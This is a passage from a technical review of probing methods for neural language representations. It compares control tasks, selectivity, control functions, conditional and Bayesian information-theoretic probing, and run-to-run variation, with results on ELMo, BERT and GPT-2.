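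The conflict is much weaker for dependency edges. A bilinear probe found the correct parent for 79.9% of words on the untrained encoder, 89.7% on the first trained layer and 84.5% on the second, with selectivities of -4.3, 6.7 and 6.2. Accuracy and selectivity are both clearly higher on the trained layers, probably because knowing a word's identity doesn't help much in finding its parent. Hewitt and Liang write that the second layer is more selective than the first for every probe. The bilinear probe is an exception, but the difference of 0.5 points is too small to matter.

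The two comparisons can also agree. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of steps through a permutation. It counts a step as decodable once the probe's selectivity reaches 0.5. On an untrained model, the same probes stayed within 0.008 of chance. An untrained network doesn't carry out the steps, so its activations don't contain the results the probe would need to score well.

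### Selectivity can rise when a layer loses information

Suppose the vectors in layer A contain each word's correct tag and nothing else. Layer B contains the same tag in the same form, plus a block of numbers that identifies the word. A linear probe gets every real tag right on both layers. On random tags, it might score 25% on layer A, where it can only guess from the real tag, and 97% on layer B. Selectivity would be 75 points for layer A and 3 for layer B, although both represent the tag equally well.

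The same point can be made with losses instead of accuracies. Let $U(T)$ be the usable information about the real tags $T$, in the sense that Hewitt and colleagues use for conditional probing. It is the amount by which the best probe of a given kind reduces the loss compared with guessing from the label frequencies alone. Let $U(C)$ be the same quantity for the control labels $C$, and let $H$ be the loss from guessing. Then

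$$L_{\text{control}} - L_{\text{target}} = \big[H(C) - H(T)\big] + U(T) - U(C).$$

The term in square brackets depends only on the labels, so it cancels when we compare two layers on the same data. A layer can therefore score higher either because the probe can use more information about the tags or because it can use less information about the random labels.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* derives a similar expression but treats the information about the control labels as constant, assuming the labels are independent of the representation. This assumption holds for labels shuffled across tokens but not for labels fixed for each word type, because the word can be identified from its vector and determines the label. In *Refit the Probe*, which swapped whole label series between sequences, control accuracy was flat across layers, so subtracting it could not change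 the ranking of the layers. On ELMo, subtracting control accuracy reversed the ranking.

This objection refutes the claim that the most selective layer represents the property best, but selectivity can still help us interpret a probe's accuracy. A probe on layer B could read the tag directly or look up the word, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features. A lookup is a less plausible explanation for the score on ELMo's second layer than for the one on the untrained encoder.

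Hewitt and Liang go too far when they say that probes on the second layer must rely on properties that emerged in training. The probe with a hidden layer learned 88.2% of the random tags from this layer, so the words are still fairly easy to recover. Real tags also take less memorising than random ones, so a probe that loses 10 points on the control task may lose very little on the real task.

### Testing what the probe memorised

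The dispute about ELMo is over how much the probe actually memorised, but a control task measures only its capacity to memorise. Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, measure memorisation with the real labels. They split the training sentences randomly into two halves and train the probe on one half. They then compare its accuracy on test words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other. Because the split is random, the two groups of words are comparable except that the probe has seen only one of them.

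They applied this to a transformer trained to translate Czech into English. With the largest training set, a linear tagging probe on the word embeddings got 93.5% of the seen words right and 88.0% of the unseen ones. On the encoder's output vectors, the figures were 95.8% and 95.9%, so there was no sign of memorisation. A probe with a hidden layer still had a gap of 1.6 points on those vectors. The test leaves out very common words because they occur in both halves, but these are the words whose tags a probe has the most opportunity to memorise.

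If Hewitt and Liang are right, this gap should be larger on the untrained encoder than on ELMo's second layer. Trained input vectors would make the result harder to interpret, because a probe can also tag an unseen word by its similarity to words it has seen.

Conditional probing is a better way to compare ELMo layers for tagging, because the probe receives the word's input vector along with whichever layer is being tested. For fine-grained English tags, this reduced the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.01. For grammatical relations, the lead shrank only from 0.18 bits to 0.13. Word identity therefore explains most of the first layer's lead in tagging, but the first layer still leads, whereas selectivity ranks the second layer higher.

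Conditional probing of the two trained layers doesn't settle how the second layer compares with random weights. Training the probe on less data might, since that is how Zhang and Bowman separated trained networks from untrained ones.

*Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents software for probing experiments, advises that comparisons between representations are more convincing if they hold across a range of probe complexities. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's second layer and the untrained encoder reverses when the probe gains a hidden layer, while their selectivity ranking for tagging stays the same. But this consistency can't rule out the objection about word identity, because a word that is harder for one probe to recover may be harder for all of them.

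### A prompting probe with the lowest selectivity

Li, Cotterell and Sachan found the same conflict when they compared probes instead of layers. Their prompting probe gives GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and reads the tag from the model's prediction of the next token. A trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens steers the frozen model towards the task. They compared this probe with two ordinary ones, on trained GPT-2 and on a version with random weights.

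| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real tags | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| With hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The prompting probe has the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2 but ranks first when the probes are compared using an untrained model. This is because its accuracy on real tags falls by 81 points when GPT-2's weights are random, compared with 51 points for the linear probe and 46 for the probe with hidden layers.

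Li and colleagues argue that the contradiction arises because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. With random weights, control accuracy fell by 67 points for prompting, far more than for either ordinary probe. The effect of the representation also explains why control accuracy varies between ELMo's layers.

Li and colleagues favour the untrained-model result over selectivity and conclude that prompting learns much less on its own than ordinary probes do, but the results don't establish this. A prompt works only through the network's layers, so randomising the weights disables the probe along with the representation. Its failure on random GPT-2 shows that the prefix can't learn tagging without a trained network, but is little evidence of what it can learn with one. On trained GPT-2, it learned three-quarters of an arbitrary labelling. Li and colleagues acknowledge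 that the prefix has trained parameters and could learn part of the target task.

The two ordinary probes also take different inputs, which may explain some of the 16-point difference in their selectivity. The linear probe uses GPT-2's last layer, while the other uses a learned mixture of all 12 layers.

Selectivity can also mislead on random GPT-2, where the prompting probe has the highest selectivity, 5.48, although it had learned almost nothing. Always predicting the most common label scores 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control task, which gives a selectivity of 6.00 without using the vectors. A selectivity this small is uninformative unless it exceeds the difference between the two majority-class baselines.

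### Training an encoder that has no use for the property

Even if both comparisons indicate that an encoder contains a property, they don't show why. An obvious explanation is that the encoder needed the property for the task it was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training encoders on data in which the property was useless.

Their training task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They built a control dataset for tense by keeping only the 69,652 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this dataset, so it can't help an encoder choose between the three answers. They built two more control datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only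 singular objects.

For comparison, they trained the same kinds of encoder on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They then froze all the encoders and trained probes to predict the property from sentence vectors. The probing data contained both values of the property equally often, so guessing would score 50%. The words that carried the property, such as the main verbs, never appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, so memorising their labels couldn't help.

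The probes were almost as accurate on encoders that did not need the property for their training task. For an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs. Across four encoders and three properties, accuracy averaged 0.8 points lower with the control datasets, and the largest drop was 2.6 points.

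The encoders had started from pretrained GloVe embeddings, which could have supplied the property. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly initialized embeddings trained only on the inference task. Tense accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, so the pretrained embeddings had contributed most of the earlier score. But accuracy was still above chance and nearly the same for the ordinary and control datasets. Probing an untrained encoder would show how much of the remaining above-chance accuracy depended on training.

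A constant property is a special case because the encoder never has to ignore variation in it. The selection was also imperfect, since the automatic tense labels matched those of an established probing dataset only 89% of the time. A second experiment with artificial data avoided both problems. The inputs were pairs of letter strings, and the second string followed from the first if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. It had no connection with the answer, but probes still detected it well above chance. When the researchers reduced the encoder from 600 units to 10, accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. The probes got worse at detecting "c", apparently because the smaller encoder had less room for information the task didn't require.

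An untrained encoder can't provide this evidence, because it removes all of training at once. If a trained encoder beats it, the property may have been useful for the task, or training may have made it easier to read as a by-product. A control dataset keeps the training task and removes only the property's usefulness. Equal probe accuracy on encoders trained on the original and control datasets undermines the inference that the task required the property, without casting doubt on the finding that the property is present.

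The method requires training a new encoder for each property, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Ravichander and colleagues expect it to work for most text classification tasks with a small set of labels. It is harder to apply to language modelling, where the model has to predict the words that carry the property. For example, a story's tense can always help a model predict the next word, unless every story has the same tense.

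### What each comparison holds fixed

Belinkov describes these methods in one notation, which shows that each changes a different component of the experiment. For example, the control function that Pimentel and colleagues propose changes the vectors, while a control dataset changes the data the network learned from. Belinkov also notes that selectivity may reverse the order of two representations even when that order is the same across different probes. A reversal isn't necessarily an error in either measurement, because the two comparisons support different claims.

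| Comparison | Held fixed | What varies | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task with one random label per word type | Network, layer, sentences, probe design | The labels | How well this probe can memorise word labels from these vectors |
| Selectivity of two equally accurate probes | Network, layer, sentences, both sets of labels | The probe design | One probe's score is less likely to come from memorising words |
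| Labels shuffled across examples | Network, layer, sentences, probe design | The link between each example and its label | The real score isn't due to chance |
| Untrained encoder | Architecture, sentences, labels, probe design | The network's weights | Training made the property easier for this probe to read |
| Input-layer baseline | Trained network, sentences, labels, probe design | The layer | The contextual layers made the property easier to read |
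| Control function | Network, sentences, labels, probe design | Whether the probe gets the full vector or a reduced one, such as a vector for the word type | The full vector contains information about the property that the reduced one lacks |
| Conditional probing | Sentences, labels, probe design, the baseline vector that both probes receive | Whether the probe also receives the layer under study | The layer adds usable information to the baseline |
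| Shuffled pretraining | Architecture, training objective, probe and its data | Word order in the pretraining text | Ordered text helped the network to encode the property |
| Control dataset | Architecture, training task, amount of training data, probe and its data | Whether the property varies in the network's training data | Whether the network encodes the property even when its task doesn't need it |

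## Whether learning the task can be separated from reading the representation

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a probe scores well because the representation encodes the property or because the probe has just learned the task, and control tasks depend on that distinction. Pimentel and colleagues call it a "false dichotomy", arguing that learning the task and reading the representation are the same thing. If they are right, there is no reason to prefer a small or selective probe, and a researcher should use whichever probe predicts best.

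### The case for the best-performing probe

Their argument runs as follows.

1. Probing estimates how much a representation $R$ tells us about a property $T$, which is their mutual information $I(T;R)$.
2. A probe's loss on held-out data gives a lower bound on this information.
3. A lower loss gives a tighter bound.
4. So the best-performing probe is the right one to use, whatever its size.

Mutual information is defined through entropy, the average uncertainty about a property:

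$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. The 16 tags in the English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used have 3.61 bits, because some are more common than others. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who sees the vector and knows the true probability of every tag given that vector. Mutual information is the reduction:

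$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Nobody knows those true probabilities $p$, so the probe supplies estimates $q$. Its average loss, the cross-entropy, is

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits the probe loses because its estimates differ from the true probabilities. It is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

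The best English tagging probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.40 bits would have given a correct but less informative lower bound of 3.21 bits.

By this reasoning, no probe can succeed without the representation. The probe learns a rule from its training labels, but its only information about a particular held-out word is the vector. Even a probe that has memorised a table of words and tags needs the vector to find the right row.

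This is correct as a claim about information. In the invented language whose words linguists sort into classes Q, R and S, a probe that memorises each word's class shows that the vectors contain information about the class, because each vector identifies its word. But Hewitt and Liang want to know whether the network itself distinguishes the classes, and mutual information doesn't measure that, so most of the dispute is about the first premise.

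### Why a vector holds no more information than its sentence

By the data-processing inequality, processing can't add information, so a network's vectors can't tell us more about $T$ than the sentence $S$ does. If the encoding is lossless, they can't tell us less either, because the sentence can be recovered from them:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

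All the terms must then be equal. On this measure, BERT adds nothing to the text and removes nothing from it.

The recovery step assumes that no two words in context ever get the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. This doesn't quite prove the assumption, because a network computes its vectors rather than drawing them at random. For example, a transformer without position embeddings gives a word the same vector however the rest of the sentence is ordered.

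Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a decoder-only transformer with random weights gives any two different prompts different last-token vectors, with probability 1. The squared distance between the two vectors is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, then show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set. Two prompts get the same vector only through deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens identical embeddings.

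If all vectors are unique, $I(T;R)$ is the same for a trained encoder, an untrained one and the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that under their definition, looking for syntax in contextual vectors is "nonsensical", and that with a perfect probe we learn about language rather than about the representation.

Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe is of limited use for studying a network, because the closer a probe comes to perfection, the less its score depends on which encoder produced the vectors. A probe with a hidden layer did no better on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained encoder. Replying to Hewitt and Liang about this result, Pimentel and colleagues recommend a more complex probe, to reduce the chance of misjudging what the model learned. But by their own theorem, a perfect probe would find the same information in ELMo's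 second layer and the untrained encoder.

They make a similar reply about the hidden-layer probe that mistook singular names ending in -s for plurals. They argue that complex probes are more accurate overall, so simple ones must misrepresent the vectors more often. This holds if the aim is to estimate $I(T;R)$, but it doesn't answer Hewitt and Liang's worry that the probe itself might have created the confusion.

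### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's score needs a baseline, but object to control tasks, partly because they remove ambiguity. They change the representation instead of the labels. A control function $c$ takes a contextual vector and returns something less informative. Theirs works out which word the vector belongs to and returns a fixed vector for that word type. The gain is the information lost in doing so:

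$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

The true gain can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality. With perfect probes, it equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. If every word in a language had only one possible tag, the gain would be zero for any encoder.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer probes with randomly chosen settings, picked the one with the lowest loss on validation data and measured its loss on test data. The probes predicted parts of speech from single words, and grammatical relations, such as subject or object, from a word and its parent.

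One control function returned the word's fastText vector. The other, called one-hot, returned a vector initialized randomly for each word type and trained with the probe. The table gives the estimated gain in bits.

| Language | Tagged training words | Tags: over fastText | Tags: over one-hot | Relations: over fastText | Relations: over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
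| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | -0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | -0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Basque | 72,869 | -0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | -0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | -0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | -0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
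| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations, it beat fastText in all eleven, and the largest gain was 0.55 bits, in English. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information than the control and conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

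The 12% is BERT's advantage over fastText as a share of the labels' total entropy, 4.48 bits. The same advantage is 16% of the 3.48 bits that fastText provides and more than half of the one bit of uncertainty that fastText leaves. Accuracy rises from 78% with fastText to 91% with BERT. "At most 12%" fairly describes the share of the total, but it makes the contribution of context sound smaller than it is.

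### Negative gains

A gain of -0.13 bits for Turkish seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. The estimate, however, is a difference between the losses of two imperfect probes, and each loss contains its own fitting error:

$$\hat{G} = G + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{R}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{R}$ is the error due to poor fit for the probe on BERT's vectors, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$ is the same error for the probe on the control vectors. The Turkish result means that this error was at least 0.13 bits larger for the BERT probe than for the fastText probe. The BERT probe had to learn how BERT's vectors relate to tags from fewer than 38,000 words, while the fastText probe received the same vector for a word every time it appeared.

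The third premise of the argument therefore doesn't hold for the gain. Improving a single probe always tightens the bound on $I(T;R)$, but the estimated gain is the difference between two lower bounds, which isn't itself a bound. A better probe on BERT raises the estimate and a better probe on the control lowers it, so the estimate depends on how much effort went into each probe.

The table shows how large these errors can be. FastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word type, so in theory they contain the same information and should give the same gain, but the estimates for Tamil tags are -0.11 and 0.99 respectively. Most of that gap probably comes from words missing from the small training set. A one-hot probe can only guess the tags of these words, whereas a fastText probe can use their spelling.

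A second check leads to the same conclusion. The gain can't exceed $H(T \mid W)$, the uncertainty about a tag given the word $W$. Pimentel and colleagues estimate this uncertainty from treebank counts as 0.26 bits for English and 0.09 for Tamil. The gain over one-hot vectors exceeds the estimate in ten of the eleven languages. They warn that such estimates are too low when many words are rare, but that can hardly explain an excess of 0.9 bits in Tamil.

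Pimentel and colleagues say they have no remedy for negative estimates and take them as a sign that the field needs a formal account of how easily a probe can extract information.

### The reply that the loss has two parts

Zhu and Rudzicz defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They rearrange the same equation to read

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

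The entropy $H(T)$ is fixed by the labels, so they argue that a low loss can come from either high mutual information, meaning the representation is rich, or low divergence, meaning the probe has learned the task. They identify these two explanations with the two sides of Hewitt and Liang's question.

A good fit alone can't explain a single low loss. The divergence between the true tag distribution and the probe's predictions can't fall below zero, so a loss of 0.23 bits on English tags is possible only if the vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. If the vectors were pure noise, even a perfectly fitted probe would have a loss of 3.61 bits.

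The split is more useful for comparing representations. Suppose a trained and an untrained encoder both contain 3.5 of the 3.6 bits of entropy in a set of tags, and their probes have losses of 0.3 and 0.8 respectively.

| Encoder | Entropy | Information | Fitting error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Untrained | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The whole difference is in the fitting error, as it must be whenever the encoders are lossless, because the information term is then the same for all of them. But the fitting error doesn't depend only on the probe. The same kind of probe, trained with the same labels, fitted one set of vectors better than the other, presumably because the network's training had arranged the information more conveniently. The term that Zhu and Rudzicz assign to the probe therefore contains everything a researcher might want to learn about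 the network.

They also say that cross-entropy is insufficient for selecting a good probe, meaning one with a low divergence. This is mistaken when the representation is fixed, because the entropy and the mutual information are then constants, so the probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy loss also has the lowest divergence.

### The claim that selectivity and gain are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz further claim that the two camps' criteria amount to the same thing. They measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task. If the control labels are independent of the vectors, this gives

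$$I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}} + \text{constant}.$$

The estimated gain has the same form if the control vectors contain no information about the tags. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent if the randomisation is done well.

Neither condition holds for the controls that the two camps proposed. The first fails because Hewitt and Liang's control labels are fixed for each word type. For a fixed representation, the information that the vectors contain about these labels is the same for every probe, but the fitting error varies. In an appendix, Zhu and Rudzicz treat the control probe as if it ignored its input, which would make this error irrelevant to the choice of probe. Yet on the same ELMo vectors, a probe with a hidden layer learned far more of the random tags than a linear probe did,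 which is the difference that selectivity was designed to detect.

The appendix also assumes that a control vector carries no information about the tag. But in English, one-hot vectors reduced the uncertainty about tags from 3.61 bits to 0.64. Pimentel and colleagues chose a control function that preserves word identity so that the gain would measure what context adds.

If both conditions held, the best possible loss on the control would be a constant. Selectivity and gain would then rank probes in the same order, but only because both would reduce to the loss on the real task. A researcher could then leave out the control, the opposite of what Zhu and Rudzicz recommend.

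Their experiment doesn't support the claim. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and compared how the criteria ranked the probes. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity by accuracy, gain by loss | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Selectivity by accuracy, selectivity by loss | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
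| Gain by accuracy, gain by loss | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Zhu and Rudzicz call the correlations in the top row high because they are similar to those in the other two rows, which they describe as strong baselines. But the baseline correlations are also close to zero, so being similar to them is not evidence of agreement. None of the three pairs they tested compares selectivity by loss with gain by loss, which would be the most direct test of the derivation.

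Under both criteria, stopping training very early made probes worse, a little weight decay helped, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear ones. These broad trends weakly support using either criterion as a rough guide to probe settings, but they fall well short of showing that the two are equivalent.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that Hewitt and Liang's work can also be understood to mean that BERT makes syntactic information easier to extract. They don't define ease of extraction, and warn that counting a probe's layers doesn't measure it adequately, since a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. The one possible definition they cite is from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

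Their quantity is the usable information behind conditional probing. For a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, it is the amount by which the vector lowers the best achievable loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

$\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. For suitably restricted linear predictors of a numerical target, it equals $R^2$ times the target's variance.

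Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the original text for anyone with unlimited computing power, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

The same can happen between two layers of a network. Suppose a layer represents each word by two numbers, each 1 or -1 with equal probability, and the word is a noun if they are equal and a verb if they differ. Neither number alone helps predict the tag, and a linear probe, which can only use a weighted sum of the two, gets 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 for nouns and -1 for verbs, and a linear probe gets the full bit. The mutual information with the tag is one bit at both layers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026)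 makes the general point that information in a highly nonlinear form may be plentiful but hardly usable.

The same puzzle arises outside probing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. Classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are short and simple. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues too make information depend on the observer's computing power, and they separate the structure that a limited observer can learn from what will always look random to it.

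Usable information is defined relative to a family of probes, such as linear probes or probes with two hidden layers. How much a given family can read from a representation has a definite answer. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe therefore still holds within each family, but the definition does not determine which family to choose.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose choosing the probe's architecture to match a part of the network. They trained a probe with exactly the form of an attention head to produce a sentence's dependency tree, in order to find out how much syntax an attention head could read from the vectors it receives. They estimated that English sentences contain 31.2 bits about their trees on average. The probe extracted at most 28.0 of these from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT (a smaller relative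 of BERT) and 25.5 from RoBERTa, each time from a middle layer. It extracted far less from an untrained BERT.

A more restricted version of the probe, similar to earlier structural probes, recovered only 23 bits. An arbitrary limit on the probe can therefore understate how much information a component of the network could extract. It is uncertain whether BERT's own attention heads use this information, since none of them produced weights that closely resembled the trees.

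### Ease of extraction with a limited number of labels

Usable information still doesn't measure how much the probe has to learn. It is defined by the best function in the family, even if finding that function would require millions of labelled words. If the family is flexible enough, usable information reduces to ordinary mutual information, and the difference between trained and untrained encoders disappears.

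Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore make information depend on the labelled data. Their probe is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a spread of beliefs about how vectors relate to tags and updates them after seeing $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$. Bayesian mutual information measures how much the vector then improves its predictions:

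$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N).$$

Both terms are average losses on real cases, using the agent's current beliefs. Before the agent has seen any labels, the vector makes no difference, so the value is zero. As $N$ grows, the value approaches the usable information, or the full mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution.

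Suppose one encoder gives all nouns similar vectors, while another gives every word type an unrelated random vector. After training on 100 labelled words, a probe on the first encoder can tag many unseen words, but a probe on the second can tag only the words it has memorised. Once the training data covers the vocabulary, both probes do equally well. Mutual information captures only this final result, whereas the Bayesian measure also captures the earlier difference between the encoders.

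The measure can also be negative, because an agent with wrong beliefs may predict worse with more input. Pimentel and Cotterell describe an agent that expects two unrelated variables to match. With two fair coins, it gives a probability of 2/3 to a match and 1/3 to a mismatch. Since each happens half the time, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac32 + \tfrac12 \log_2 3 \approx 1.085 \text{ bits},$$

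compared with 1 bit if it ignores the other coin. Ordinary mutual information between the coins is zero, but for this agent it is about -0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell tested the framework on parts of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They ran 50 experiments for each task and language, using probes with zero to two hidden layers and training sets ranging from one example to the whole treebank. They compared contextual models with fastText and with a fixed random vector for each word type.

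Information was much harder to extract from the random vectors, but with enough training data they came close to fastText, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this for two sets of vectors that both identify the word. The pattern also fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that an untrained network falls far behind a trained one when the probe has only 1% of its labels. Of the models compared, ALBERT made information easiest to extract in English. Multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText in the other three languages.

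For English grammatical relations, the contextual models gave negative information when labels were scarce, while fastText already helped. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting by probes with many inputs and weak priors. The negative gains in the earlier study may have a similar cause, though here negative values are a legitimate result rather than a failed estimate.

The framework gives the fitting error a more exact meaning. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that for a fully Bayesian agent whose possible beliefs include the truth, the divergence equals the information that further data would provide about the agent's own parameters. It therefore measures how much of the task the probe still has to learn. Zhu and Rudzicz use the term in nearly the opposite way, since they treat a low divergence as the sign that the probe has learned the task.

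Voita and Titov's description length also depends on how quickly a probe learns. In one version, it adds up the probe's losses on each new example as the training set grows, so it corresponds to the area under a learning curve. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their own measure because it converges as more data is added, whereas description length keeps growing. But their measure gives a whole curve instead of a single number. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) applies their approach to networks that process graphs, and also increases the amount of probing data step by step.

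### Points still in dispute

Both sides accept the equation that splits the loss into entropy, information and fitting error, but they disagree about which part a probing study should measure. Pimentel and Cotterell are much closer to Hewitt and Liang's position than the earlier paper was. They agree that a perfect probe with unlimited data reveals nothing useful about a representation, but still reject limiting the probe as the remedy. They think ease of extraction should depend on the probe's knowledge of the task, while Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, focus on its capacity or complexity. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) still lists memorisation by large probes as a subject of debate.

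There is also no agreed number of labelled examples at which to compare two representations. On English grammatical relations, fastText is better with few examples and the contextual models with many, so the ranking depends on the number chosen. The results also depend on the prior beliefs and the probe design. Pimentel and Cotterell could only approximate the Bayesian agent, by training ordinary networks with a penalty on large weights.

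Finally, easy extraction doesn't show that the network learned the property. Random layers made handwritten digits easier for Alain and Bengio's linear probes to recognise, so even untrained layers can make information more usable. Pimentel and Cotterell's random baseline has one fixed vector per word and no contextual layers. Comparing against it can show that trained word vectors are easier to learn from than random ones, but a claim about the contextual layers would need the same learning curves for an untrained encoder.

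## Variation across probe seeds, model seeds and data splits

A probe's accuracy varies slightly between runs, and many of the differences between probes and layers are small. Hewitt and Liang appear to have measured the same bilinear dependency probe on ELMo's first layer twice with default settings, and they report an accuracy of 89.0% in one table and 89.7% in another. For the dependency probe with one hidden layer, the two values are 92.3% and 92.5%. Neither table has error bars.

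Both tables report accuracy on the development set, so the gap can't come from different test sentences. The probes may have started from different random weights or seen the sentences in a different order. But the bilinear probe's control accuracy also rose, from 82.4% to 83.0%, so a small change in the training procedure is also possible. A gap of 0.7 points between two supposedly identical probes makes smaller gaps hard to interpret, such as the 0.6 points between the bilinear probe with dropout and the one that Hewitt and Liang picked for its selectivity.

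### Five sources of variation

| Source | How to measure it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's initial weights and order of training examples | Retrain the probe with new seeds | Comparisons between probe designs |
| Draw of control labels | Draw new labels and retrain the control probe | Selectivity |
| Split into training and test data | Repeat the experiment with new splits | Claims about how well such a probe learns from this amount of data |
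| Choice of test items | Calculate a standard error or resample the items | Claims about text beyond the test set |
| Pretraining seed | Pretrain the network again | Claims about a training method or an architecture |

A claim about one trained network, such as "ELMo's first layer makes parts of speech easier to read than its second", has to allow for the first four sources of variation. A claim about a training method, such as "Language modelling teaches a network more syntax than translation does", also requires several networks trained on each task. Sinha and colleagues partly met this requirement by pretraining each of their models three times.

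Researchers can sometimes remove nearly all variation across probe seeds. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained their linear probes almost exactly to the single minimum of the training loss, so a new seed would have given practically the same probe.

The random draw of control labels may also affect selectivity, though this is easy to overlook. In Hewitt and Liang's dependency control task, one draw decides whether every "the" attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last, and some of these rules may be easier for a probe to learn than others. Mehrafarin and Konstas drew new random labels for each of their 25 tasks, so their average selectivity also averages over 25 draws, but the value for any one task depends on a single draw.

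### Two probes on the same 1,000 items

Suppose probe A labels 63% of 1,000 test items correctly and probe B labels 61% correctly. If the two probes' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{1000} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. The observed difference of 2 points is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to the choice of test items.

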